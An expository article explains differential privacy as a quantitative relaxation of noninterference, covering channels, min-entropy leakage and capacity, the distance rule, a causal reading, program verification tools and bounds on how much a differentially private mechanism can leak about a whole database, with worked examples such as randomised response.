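# Differential privacy as quantitative noninterference: its bounds on information leakage and what the numbers mean

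## What are noninterference, information channels and differential privacy?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on sensitive data. An organisation that holds many people's records adds randomness to whatever it publishes, and a number, ε (epsilon), limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of the published results. The definition dates from 2006, and *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) gives the updated version. The most prominent use of differential privacy so far was in the published tables of the 2020 US census, according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025).

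Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security close to differential privacy, measures how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about its secret inputs, usually in bits. Both fields can be read as relaxations of noninterference, the strict requirement that a secret have no effect on what an observer sees. Differential privacy uses ε instead of bits, and ε is harder to interpret. It bounds a ratio of probabilities, but someone deciding whether to hand over a medical record would rather know what a snoop could do with the result. Quantitative information flow provides the tools for translating ε into those terms.

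### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference between groups of users on a shared machine, as a simple way to state what a secure computer system must prevent. One group does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the second group can see. Goguen and Meseguer compare any sequence of commands from all the users with the same sequence after the first group's commands are deleted. Each member of the second group must see the same output in both cases, for every possible sequence. For example, suppose the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist at the start. That user will always be told that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

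Later work often uses a smaller setting: a program with a secret input H (for "high") and a public output L (for "low"). Noninterference then means that changing H never changes L. This program satisfies it:

```
read H
L := 0
```

This one fails as badly as a program can:

```
read H
L := H
```

Noninterference requires that a program's public output not depend on the secret, which rules out many useful systems. A password checker has to reject wrong guesses, and each rejection reveals that the password is not that guess. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the similar example of an election, where the individual votes are secret but the tally, which depends on them, has to be public.

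This problem is especially clear in statistical databases. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 across its 25 employees. It then hires a 26th, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can use the two averages to work out that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000, though neither announcement mentions him. Publishing only one of the averages would still violate noninterference, because an exact average depends on every salary in it. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly say that their approach does not address logical or statistical inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

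Noninterference is also a yes-or-no property. The password checker and a program that prints the password on the screen both fail it, but a useful theory has to distinguish between them.

### Channels, priors and posteriors

Researchers measure leaks using a *channel*, a concept from information theory. A channel is a table with one row for each possible secret x and one column for each possible output y. The entry p(y|x) is the probability that the system produces y when the secret is x, so every row sums to 1. A program without randomness has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Under noninterference, all the rows are identical.

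In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a way to survey people about things they would rather not admit. It is a small channel, and most of what follows uses it as an example. In the version that Fioretto and colleagues describe, the respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. The report is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

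| True answer | Report "yes" | Report "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| no | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Any respondent can attribute an embarrassing answer to the coin, but an analyst can still estimate how many people have the property. If 300 people out of 1,000 have it, the expected number of "yes" reports is 3/4 × 300 + 1/4 × 700 = 400. An analyst who sees about 400 can solve the same equation for the number of people with the property and get about 300.

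The channel describes the system and nothing else. What an observer concludes also depends on the *prior*, the probabilities π(x) that the observer gives to the possible secrets beforehand. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probabilities after the observer has seen output y:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) π(x) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of the output, the sum of p(y|x) π(x) over all secrets x. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a respondent's true answer is "yes". A "yes" report has overall probability 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.3, of which 0.075 comes from a true "yes", so the posterior probability of a true "yes" is 0.075/0.3 = 25%. After a "no" report, that probability is about 3.6%.

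### Vulnerability, leakage and capacity

A posterior is a whole list of probabilities, and a measure of leakage has to boil it down to a number. Smith builds that number from a concrete threat, an adversary who gets one try at guessing the secret. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the probability that the guess is right. Before any output appears, the best strategy is to name the most probable secret, so

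V(X) = the largest π(x).

Once an output y appears, the adversary names whichever secret is now most probable. Averaged over all the outputs, the chance of success is

V(X|Y) = the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest value of π(x) p(y|x).

*Min-entropy* is vulnerability on a logarithmic scale, −log₂ V. *Min-entropy leakage* is how much it falls when the adversary sees the output, which is log₂(V(X|Y)/V(X)). One bit of leakage means the chance of a correct guess has doubled. Considering only one guess is less restrictive than it looks, because m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability. Very roughly, if the adversary has a real chance with a realistic number of guesses, it also has a real chance with one.

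When Smith wrote, most researchers used Shannon entropy instead. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to transmit the secret. They measured the leak as mutual information, the fall in Shannon entropy once the output is visible. Smith objected that Shannon entropy can stay high even when the secret is easy to guess. Two programs illustrate this. Let H be a 64-bit number with all values equally likely.

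- Program A copies H to the output if H is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- Program B always outputs the last 9 bits of H.

The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for A and 9 bits for B, which makes B the worse leak. But A hands over the entire secret one time in eight, while an adversary who has seen B's output still faces 55 unknown bits and guesses right with probability 1 in 2⁵⁵. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for A and 9 for B, the right order for someone worried about a lucky guess. (Other worries call for other measures, and gain functions, which score each possible guess by what it is worth to the adversary, later made room for them.)

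Min-entropy leakage can also miss a change in the observer's beliefs. For the earlier respondent with a 10% prior, the observer's best guess before the report is "no", which has a 90% chance of being right. After a "yes" report, "no" is still the better guess, with a 75% chance of being right. The observer therefore guesses "no" whatever the report and is right 90% of the time overall, so the leakage is exactly zero, even though a "yes" report raises the probability of the embarrassing answer from 10% to 25%.

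One remedy is to take the worst case over all priors. The *min-capacity* of a channel is the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior can produce; other authors call it Bayes capacity or maximal leakage. It sounds laborious to compute, but Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, proved that one can read it off the table. Take the largest entry in each column, add these maxima up, and take the logarithm:

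min-capacity = log₂ of the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest p(y|x).

Each term in V(X|Y) is the largest value of π(x) p(y|x) for one output y, which is at most the largest π(x) times the largest p(y|x) in that column. The largest π(x) is V(X), so dividing V(X|Y) by V(X) leaves at most the sum of the column maxima. When the prior is uniform, every π(x) is the same and the ratio equals this sum, so the uniform prior always attains the maximum.

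The formula also implies that a channel has zero min-capacity, and so leaks nothing under any prior, exactly when all its rows are identical, which is noninterference. Each row sums to 1, and the column maxima are at least as large as the entries of any row, so the maxima sum to at least 1. Their sum is exactly 1, giving a min-capacity of log₂ 1 = 0, only when every row equals the row of maxima.

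For the survey question, the column maxima are both 3/4. They sum to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits. An observer who initially considers both answers equally likely guesses right half the time before seeing the report and three quarters of the time after seeing it.

For programs without randomness, every column maximum is 1, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A password checker with a fixed guess has two outputs and leaks at most one bit. With a million equally likely passwords, running it raises the chance of guessing the password from one in a million to two in a million. A program that prints the password has a million outputs and a min-capacity of about 20 bits, and it raises that chance to 1. Min-capacity distinguishes these two programs, while noninterference does not.

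The password checker's one bit of leakage is an average, however. In the rare run where the fixed guess is right, the observer learns the whole password. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, see this averaging as the main difference from differential privacy, which considers the worst output, however improbable. They suggest that averages suit a company, which can spread the cost of single incidents, while the worst case matters to an individual, who may be seriously harmed by one breach.

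### Differential privacy

Two databases are *adjacent* if they differ in one person's record. Some authors mean that one database contains an extra person, others that the two have equal size and one record has different contents. The choice matters when comparing numbers, since swapping a record amounts to one removal plus one addition and can double ε. A *mechanism* is any randomised procedure that takes a database and produces an output. In the definition of Dwork and colleagues, a mechanism M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every pair of adjacent databases x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

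Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so the two probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of each other. For small ε that factor is close to 1 + ε; at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105. As Sarwate and colleagues stress, a differentially private mechanism is itself a channel, with databases as its secrets. When there are finitely many outputs, it is enough to check that, within each column of the channel matrix, the entries for any two adjacent databases differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

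In the survey, a single person's answer is the whole database, so the two rows represent adjacent databases. The entries in each column are 3/4 and 1/4, a ratio of 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. To achieve a chosen ε instead, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1 this is about 52.5%, so the response is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities rather than their difference because a mechanism can keep the difference small and still expose people's records. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that publishes each person's full record with some small probability, say 1 in 1,000. Changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 0.001, yet in a database of a million people the mechanism publishes about a thousand full records. An output that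 contains Alice's record has probability zero if she is not in the database and a positive probability if she is, so no finite ε can bound the ratio.

ε also cannot be as small as the error probabilities that cryptographers are used to. Changing at most n records, one at a time, turns any database of n people into any other of the same size, and each change alters the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is far below 1/n, all databases of that size therefore produce nearly the same outputs, and the published statistic is useless. With a moderate ε, the loss of accuracy can still be small. For a simple count, random noise of typical size 1/ε is enough, however many people are in the database.

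The definition contains no prior, so it holds whatever the adversary already knows. ε limits only the difference that Alice's own record makes, so the adversary may still learn something about her. Suppose Alice smokes, and a differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease. Anyone who knows she smokes will now think she is at higher risk, but they would have reached almost the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study.

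Much of the definition's practical appeal comes from two further properties. The first is immunity to *post-processing*, which means that anything someone computes from the output, without going back to the data, is still ε-differentially private. If a function g turns outputs into new results, then g's result lands in a set S exactly when the original output lands in the set of values that g sends into S, and the inequality already covers that set. If g has randomness of its own, it is a mixture of such functions, and the inequality still holds after averaging over them.

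The second property is *basic composition*. If one mechanism is ε₁-differentially private and another, with independent randomness, is ε₂-differentially private, releasing both outputs is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. Independent probabilities multiply, so the bounds on their ratios multiply too, giving e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Two hospitals with overlapping patients can each run an ε-differentially private analysis without consulting the other, and patients of both still have a 2ε guarantee. Alvim and colleagues noted in 2015 that quantitative information flow had no comparably simple rule.

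Repeating the survey question can raise ε without raising min-capacity. Asking the respondent a second time, with fresh coins, doubles ε to 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20, so two "yes" reports are nine times as probable from a true "yes" as from a true "no". The combined channel has four outputs, with column maxima of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, which still sum to 1.5. The observer's chance of guessing right stays at 0.75, because when the two reports disagree the observer can do no better than a coin toss. A third question raises that chance to about 0.84. The general theorem linking ε to min-capacity gives only an upper bound, so min-capacity need not rise whenever ε does.

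## In what sense is differential privacy a quantitative form of noninterference?

Noninterference and differential privacy both compare a system's behaviour on two inputs, which differ in the secret for noninterference and in one person's record for differential privacy. The two requirements coincide at ε = 0, subject to a condition on which databases count as adjacent. When ε is above zero, they differ in ways that affect what can be guaranteed for a given ε.

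### Comparing two runs

Many software requirements apply to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a log of a single run can check whether that run broke the rule, and the program complies if all its runs do. Noninterference, however, requires comparing runs. A log in which a program printed 0 is evidence of a leak only if the program would have printed something else with a different secret and the same public inputs. Clarkson and Schneider therefore treat noninterference as a *hyperproperty*, their term for a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs.

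Two runs of a deterministic program are enough to show that it violates noninterference if they have the same public inputs but different secrets and produce different public outputs. An analyst can rule out such violations by combining two copies of the program into one larger program and proving that the copies' public outputs agree whenever their public inputs match. This turns a question about pairs of runs into one about single runs of the larger program.

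Differential privacy is also a hyperproperty, but in the coin-flip survey no pair of runs can show a violation. Either true answer can lead to either report, so any two reports are consistent with ε = ln 3 and with every other positive ε. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of each output on two adjacent databases, meaning how often that output would appear over many runs on each. Clarkson and Schneider's framework also covers this case because it can represent probabilistic systems.

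Removing some of a system's possible behaviors can break a hyperproperty, but it cannot break a single-run rule. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit still meets the specification, but it reveals the secret. The survey has the same weakness. If a respondent's coin always lands tails, a fair coin could have produced every report, but every report is true.

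### What happens at ε = 0

Suppose a mechanism M is differentially private with ε = 0. Since e⁰ = 1, any two adjacent databases x and x′ and any set S of outputs satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] and Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(x) ∈ S].

The two probabilities are therefore equal, so adjacent databases have identical rows in the channel. If the adjacency graph is *connected*, meaning that a chain of adjacent databases links any two, then all the rows are identical. This is noninterference for a randomised program, usually called probabilistic noninterference, and it also means zero min-capacity. Conversely, identical rows satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Bailie and Gong (2023) conclude in *Differential Privacy* that only a release of pure noise achieves ε = 0.

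Whether the graph is connected depends on the definition of adjacency. If adjacent databases differ by one added or removed person, removing and adding people one at a time can turn any database into any other, so the graph is connected. If adjacent databases have equal size and differ in the contents of one record, no chain links databases of different sizes. A mechanism that outputs the exact number of records then has ε = 0, but with 1,000 possible sizes its min-capacity is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. As Bailie and Gong point out, differential privacy places no restriction on what a mechanism does across unconnected databases. The same lack of restriction arises when an agency decides to publish certain totals exactly.

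A deterministic program satisfies differential privacy only if it satisfies noninterference. Its channel matrix contains only zeros and ones, so if two adjacent rows differ, some column has a 1 in one row and a 0 in the other, and no finite ε bounds their ratio. A program that outputs an exact average salary therefore fails for every ε. A password checker also fails if any two passwords count as adjacent, even though it leaks at most one bit of min-entropy. ε provides a scale between perfect secrecy and none only for randomised programs.

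### The distance rule

Let x and x′ be databases that are d steps apart, so that there is a chain x₀, x₁, …, x_d from x₀ = x to x_d = x′ in which each database is adjacent to the next. Applying the definition once per step gives

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(εd) · Pr[M(x_d) ∈ S].

Output probabilities for inputs d steps apart therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(εd). At ε = 0.1, one changed record allows a factor of about 1.1, ten allow 2.7, and a hundred allow about 22,000. The guarantee is thus weaker for groups. For a family of four at ε = 0.5, the maximum factor is e² ≈ 7.4, compared with 1.6 for each member alone. The same rule also leads to a bound on leakage about the whole database.

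The factor e^(εd) cannot be made smaller in general. Suppose d people answer the survey question, each flipping their own coins. If all the true answers are "yes", the probability of d "yes" reports is (3/4)^d, and if they are all "no", it is (1/4)^d. The ratio is 3^d, which equals e^(εd) for ε = ln 3.

Taking logarithms turns these factors into distances. Bailie and Gong define the distance between two output distributions P and Q as the largest value of |ln(P(S)/Q(S))| over all sets S of outputs. The distance rule then becomes

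distance between M(x) and M(x′) ≤ ε × (number of steps between x and x′).

A function is *Lipschitz* with constant K if its outputs are never more than K times as far apart as its inputs. In differential privacy, ε is a Lipschitz constant because it limits how far the output distribution can move for each record that changes. Noninterference is the case where ε is zero.

If the logarithmic distance between two distributions is finite, they have the same possible outputs. So for every finite ε, however large, no output can rule out a connected database with certainty. Bailie and Gong show that the common relaxations of differential privacy, which measure closeness in other ways, do not guarantee this.

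Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another, which explains how much noise a mechanism needs. Suppose a numerical query q changes by at most c when one record changes, and the mechanism adds *Laplace noise*, a random number z whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The densities of a published value y under x and x′ are proportional to e^(−|y − q(x)|/b) and e^(−|y − q(x′)|/b). Their ratio is at most e^(|q(x) − q(x′)|/b), by the triangle inequality. The query has Lipschitz constant c and the noise step has constant 1/b, so the mechanism has constant c/b. Choosing b = c/ε makes it ε-differentially private. A count changes by at most 1, so it needs noise with b = 10 at ε = 0.1.

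### Proving that code satisfies the definition

A correct formula does not guarantee a correct program, and checking a long program by hand is tedious and error-prone. *Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, a survey by Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, describes several ways to automate the work. One is Fuzz, a programming language whose type checker tracks Lipschitz constants, or *sensitivities*. When one function's result feeds into another, the checker multiplies their sensitivities. When a program uses the same input twice, the checker adds the sensitivities of the two uses.

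The survey's example is a query for the number of hospital patients over 40. The program first selects those patients. One extra record in the database adds at most one record to the selection, so this step has sensitivity 1. Counting the selected records also has sensitivity 1, and adding suitable noise contributes a factor of ε, so the product is ε. Fuzz measures the distance between output distributions by their largest log-ratio, so sensitivity ε is ε-differential privacy, and a theorem about the language guarantees that every program of this type has it. When a program's sensitivity depends on its inputs, for example through the number of times a loop repeats, Fuzz can prove only an infinite bound. A later version, DFuzz, addresses this by adding information about sizes to the types.

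In program logics, the analyst reasons about two copies of the program side by side, starting from adjacent databases, and tries to show that both end with the same output. When the copies add Laplace noise of scale b to values that differ by k, the analyst may treat the two noisy results as equal by adding k/b to a running total. The final total is the program's ε. When there is no noise and ε is 0, this is the two-copy proof of noninterference.

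McIver and Morgan, in *Proving that Programs are Differentially Private*, restate the definition as a bet. All secrets are equally likely at first. After seeing the output, an adversary may decline to bet or may name two adjacent secrets, x and x′. The adversary then wins 1 if the secret is x, loses e^ε if it is x′, and otherwise neither wins nor loses. A mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when no output makes a bet profitable on average. In the survey, a "yes" report makes a true "yes" three times as probable as a true "no", so the expected profit from betting on "yes" is 3/4 − e^ε/4. This is zero at ε = ln 3 and 1/4 at ε = ln 2, so the survey satisfies differential privacy at ln 3 but not at ln 2. McIver and Morgan run this test on code with Kuifje, a tool that computes the adversary's posteriors for small programs.

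Systems that answer a series of queries while new data arrive need a method that follows them over time. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta, 2018) models them as automata that move between states with given probabilities, and calls the required property *differential noninterference*. Its proof method adapts "unwinding", which Goguen and Meseguer developed for noninterference in 1984. In unwinding, one defines a relation between states that look alike to the observer and shows that every step of the system preserves it. The relation resembles a *probabilistic bisimulation*, which matches states that behave alike with the same probabilities. Differential noninterference needs a family of relations, one for each amount of privacy loss still allowed. A person has to propose the family, which an algorithm can then check in polynomial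 time.

The main example shows why this is worth doing. The system keeps each person's record for at most t queries, and each query is ε-differentially private. The total privacy loss is 2tε rather than the expected tε, because the system has limited memory and ignores new records when a storage slot is full. One extra record can therefore keep someone else's out, so the stored databases differ by one addition and one removal. This doubles the privacy loss for each query from ε to 2ε.

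### Small differences add up

Definitions of noninterference often start from an equivalence relation, "looks the same to the observer". This relation is transitive, so if a looks the same as b and b looks the same as c, then a looks the same as c. It divides the possible states into classes whose members the observer cannot tell apart. Closeness within ε is not transitive. If the output distributions for a and b are ε apart, and those for b and c are too, then those for a and c may be 2ε apart. Closeness therefore doesn't divide databases into classes, and a long chain of databases, each barely distinguishable from the next, can connect two that are easy to tell apart.

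This makes useful statistics possible. Suppose a study of 10,000 people publishes the number who have some disease, with Laplace noise added at ε = 0.1. True counts of 3,000 and 3,001 are almost impossible to distinguish, since no published figure is more than about 1.1 times as probable under one as under the other. True counts of 3,000 and 4,000 are at least 1,000 steps apart, so the distance rule allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is no restriction in practice. Anyone who reads a published figure of 3,004 can be practically certain that the true count was not 4,000. Noninterference would require identical outputs at every step from 3,000 to 4,000, and therefore at the two ends.

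According to Tschantz and colleagues, the main difference between the two properties is that differential privacy lets outputs become less similar as inputs move further apart. Noninterference protects the secret as a whole, while differential privacy ensures that each person's record has little effect on the output when everyone else's records stay the same. For all the records together, differential privacy gives only the much weaker guarantee of the distance rule.

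### A property of causes

Noninterference is a property of what would happen to the output if someone changed the secret. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy is the same kind of property. They also argue that a long dispute about its assumptions arises because people read it as a claim about statistical association.

Their example is a health survey whose participants include Ada and her son Byron, who are at risk of the same genetic disease. To get simple numbers, suppose that their true answers always match and that each reports through the coin-flip survey. There are two ways to ask how much Ada's record affects the chance of two "yes" reports:

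- *Conditioning* compares families in which Ada's record is "yes" with families in which it is "no". Byron's record differs along with hers, so the probabilities are 9/16 and 1/16, a ratio of 9.
- *Intervening* overwrites Ada's record and leaves Byron's alone. Byron's chance of reporting "yes" is the same in both cases, so the ratio is 3/4 to 1/4, which is 3.

The survey has e^ε = 3, so ε limits the effect of the intervention and does not limit the association. Causal models write an intervention as do(D = d), where D is Ada's record and d the value someone gives it. Tschantz and colleagues prove that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to the following condition, for every person, every pair of values d and d′, every output o and every population from which the records might come:

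Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)].

The proof is short. Write r for everyone else's records. The left-hand probability is an average over r:

Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] = the sum, over all r, of Pr[r] · Pr[M(d, r) = o].

Replacing d with d′ changes each Pr[M(d, r) = o] by a factor of at most e^ε. The weights Pr[r] stay the same, because overwriting Ada's record does not affect anyone else's, so the average also changes by at most this factor. Conditioning would replace the weights with Pr[r | D = d], which depend on d when records are related, so the argument would fail. For the converse, we can choose a population in which everyone else's records are certain to be some particular r. The sum then has a single term, and the condition becomes the original definition. A condition on one actual population would be too weak, because a mechanism could expose people in combinations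 of records that never occur in that population.

The condition concerns the record Ada hands over, not the fact it records. Changing what she writes on the form can affect the output only through her own record. Changing her genes would also change Byron's, so the effect could reach the output through both records, for a total of up to 2ε.

Several papers have said that differential privacy assumes independent records, or an adversary who already knows every record but one. Tschantz and colleagues reply that differential privacy needs one of these assumptions to provide the stronger, associative guarantee, but neither to provide the causal one. The disagreement is about which guarantee people should want. The causal guarantee is more useful to Ada when she is deciding whether to take part in a study. It limits what medical researchers call the *risk ratio*, the probability of an event with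 some intervention divided by its probability without it. Suppose Ada would have a 2% chance of being refused insurance if she stayed out of a study with ε = 0.1. Taking part can raise that chance to at most about 2.2%, provided her record reaches the insurer only through the published results. If she is worried about what the study will reveal about people like her, staying out will barely help. She would have to persuade others to stay out too, and Tschantz and colleagues accept that the associative view is better suited to such collective decisions.

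The causal reading also suggests how to test a system whose code is secret. An investigator can submit chosen records, change one, and compare the outputs using ordinary experimental statistics. The test needs no information about the population the real records come from.

The two readings agree at ε = 0, and the dispute arises only when some influence is allowed. At ε = 0, all the rows of the channel are identical, so the output is statistically independent of the entire database and related records have no influence that could add up.

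Min-entropy leakage and mutual information are measures of association that depend on both the prior and the channel, while ε depends on the channel alone. Any translation between ε and these measures therefore has to account for the prior. According to the review by Tschantz and colleagues, Alvim and colleagues do this by making assumptions about how the data are distributed, and Cuff and Yu, who relate differential privacy to mutual information, assume an adversary who knows all the records but one.

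Min-capacity is the leakage under the worst prior, so a bound on it for the whole database holds even when records are related. Leakage about Ada's record alone depends on the channel from her record to the output. Each entry in that channel is an average over everyone else's records, weighted by how likely those records are in the population given hers. Her leakage can therefore depend on how closely her record is related to the others.

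## How much can a differentially private mechanism leak about a whole database?

Under the distance rule, a mechanism that reveals little about any one record may still reveal a good deal about the whole database. Alvim and colleagues worked out the most it can reveal, measured as min-entropy leakage.

In their model, a database holds one record for each of u people, and each record takes one of v possible values. One of these values can mean "not in the database", so u counts everyone who might take part. There are v^u possible databases, and two of them are adjacent if they differ in one person's value. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private, then for every prior

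leakage about the whole database ≤ u · log₂( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

The adversary succeeds only by guessing every record in the database correctly. Seeing the output multiplies the chance of success by at most v·e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) per person, where v is the number of values a record can take. With yes-or-no records and ε = ln 3, as in the coin-flip survey, that factor is 1.5. The bound on leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the combined factor for all u people. It is zero at ε = 0 and approaches u·log₂v, the number of bits needed to write the database down, as ε grows.

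The formula assumes that adjacent databases differ in one person's value. If they instead differ by one added or removed person, the formula needs 2ε in place of ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) proves that ε-differential privacy under this second definition guarantees 2ε for changes of value. If the only two values are "present" and "absent", the definitions agree and the formula keeps ε.

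### Proving the bound

The leakage under any prior is at most the min-capacity, which is the logarithm of the sum of the channel matrix's column maxima, so it is enough to show that this sum is at most (v·e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε))^u. The proof rearranges the matrix into a more regular one with the same sum and the same ε.

The first step moves the column maxima to the diagonal. It assigns each output to the database that makes it most probable, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and merges all outputs assigned to the same database. The merged output is the adversary's best guess when all databases are equally likely. The new matrix has one column for each database, with zeros in the column of any database that receives no outputs. Merging is post-processing, so the matrix is still ε-differentially private. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the maxima of the columns merged into its column, so it is the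 maximum of the new column, and the diagonal adds up to the original sum of column maxima.

Some databases may be easier to guess than others, so the diagonal entries may differ. The second step evens them out using the symmetry of the database graph. Relabelling one person's values, for instance by swapping "smoker" and "non-smoker", keeps adjacent databases adjacent. Relabellings can turn any database into any other, a property that graph theorists call *vertex-transitivity*. Applying a relabelling to both the rows and the columns reorders the diagonal entries and leaves ε unchanged. The average of the matrices for all possible relabellings has the same number m in every diagonal position. Its rows still sum to 1, and it is still ε-differentially private because averaging preserves the inequality. There are v^u diagonal entries, so the sum we want to bound is v^u · m.

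For any databases i and j that are d steps apart, the entry in row i and column j is at least m·e^(−εd), by the distance rule, because column j has m on its diagonal. In every row, each wrong guess therefore has at least some minimum probability, which increases with m.

A database exactly d steps from i differs from i in the values of d of the u people, and each of those d people can have any of the v − 1 other values. There are therefore C(u, d)·(v − 1)^d such databases, where C(u, d) is the number of ways to choose d people out of u.

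Since row i sums to 1,

1 ≥ m · (the sum, over d from 0 to u, of C(u, d)·(v − 1)^d·e^(−εd)) = m · (1 + (v − 1)·e^(−ε))^u.

The equality follows from the binomial theorem. Rearranging gives m ≤ (e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε))^u, and multiplying by v^u and taking the logarithm gives the theorem's bound. m is also the adversary's chance of guessing the whole database correctly when all databases are equally likely beforehand.

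### A mechanism that reaches the bound

The only inequality in the proof comes from the distance rule. A mechanism reaches the bound if the rule holds with equality everywhere, so Alvim and colleagues define one that publishes a complete database z with probability

p(z|x) = m · e^(−ε·d(x, z)), where m = (e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε))^u

and d(x, z) is the number of records in which z differs from the true database x. Changing one record of x changes this distance by at most 1, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

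The formula is a product of one factor per person, so the mechanism treats each person independently. It reports a person's true value with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and each of the other values with probability 1/(v − 1 + e^ε). For v = 2 this is randomised response. A coin-flip survey of u people, which is randomised response with ε = ln 3, therefore leaks as much about all their answers together as any mechanism with that ε can.

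Alvim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a database of eye colours for Alice and Bob, where each record is "absent", "blue" or "coal black". With u = 2 people and v = 3 values, there are nine possible databases. At ε = ln 2, the mechanism reports each record correctly with probability 1/2 and reports each of the two wrong values with probability 1/4.

| Records reported wrongly | Number of databases | Probability of each | Total probability |
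|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The factor per person is 3 · 2/(2 + 2) = 1.5, and the bound is 2·log₂1.5 ≈ 1.17 bits. If all nine databases are equally likely at first, the chance of guessing both records correctly rises from 1/9 to 1/4. No other mechanism with ε = ln 2 can raise it above 1/4.

### Larger databases and better-informed adversaries

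The next table gives the bound for 100 people with yes-or-no records. The last column assumes that all 2¹⁰⁰ databases are equally likely beforehand.

| ε | Maximum leakage | Maximum chance of naming the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 bits | about 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 1 | 54.8 bits | about 1 in 40 trillion |
| 5 | 99.03 bits | 51% |

In the last case, where ε = 5, a mechanism can leak almost all of the 100 bits, and an adversary who started with practically no chance of getting every record right is more likely than not to do so. Alvim and colleagues conclude that this combination of parameters is not safe.

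An adversary can guess many people's records correctly even when the chance of guessing the whole database is low, as in the middle row. With randomised response at ε = 1, each report is true with probability 73%, so an adversary who believes every report gets about 73 of the 100 records right. The chance of getting all 100 right is tiny because a single mistake counts as failure.

The theorem covers every prior because leakage is the ratio of the adversary's chance of success after seeing the output to the chance before. Prior knowledge raises both chances, and the theorem limits only their ratio. Limiting the final chance itself requires an assumption about the prior, as Alvim and colleagues emphasise.

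For example, suppose an adversary knows that 100 people all have the same true answer, and considers "all yes" and "all no" equally likely. If the people answer by randomised response at ε = 0.1, the majority of their reports matches the true answer about 69% of the time. This raises the adversary's chance of guessing the whole database from 50% to 69%, a leakage of about 0.47 bits. The limit of 7.0 bits is uninformative here because it allows the chance to grow by a factor of 131, when a chance of 50% can at most double.

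### The bound of Barthe and Köpf

Barthe and Köpf were the first to connect ε with the min-entropy leakage of a whole database (*Information-theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, 2011). They studied the case v = 2, where the secret is who is in the database, and derived upper bounds using a connection with coding theory. Their simplest bound was uε·log₂e bits, according to *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2020).

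This simple bound also follows from the distance rule alone. No two databases are more than u steps apart, so each column maximum is at most e^(εu) times the entry in any chosen row. The entries in that row sum to 1, so the column maxima sum to at most e^(εu). For 100 people with yes-or-no records, this gives 14.4 bits at ε = 0.1, about twice the true maximum. At ε = 5 it gives 721 bits, although the whole database contains only 100. At small ε, the true maximum is about (v − 1)/v times the simple bound, which is half of it for yes-or-no records and 99% of it for records with 100 possible values.

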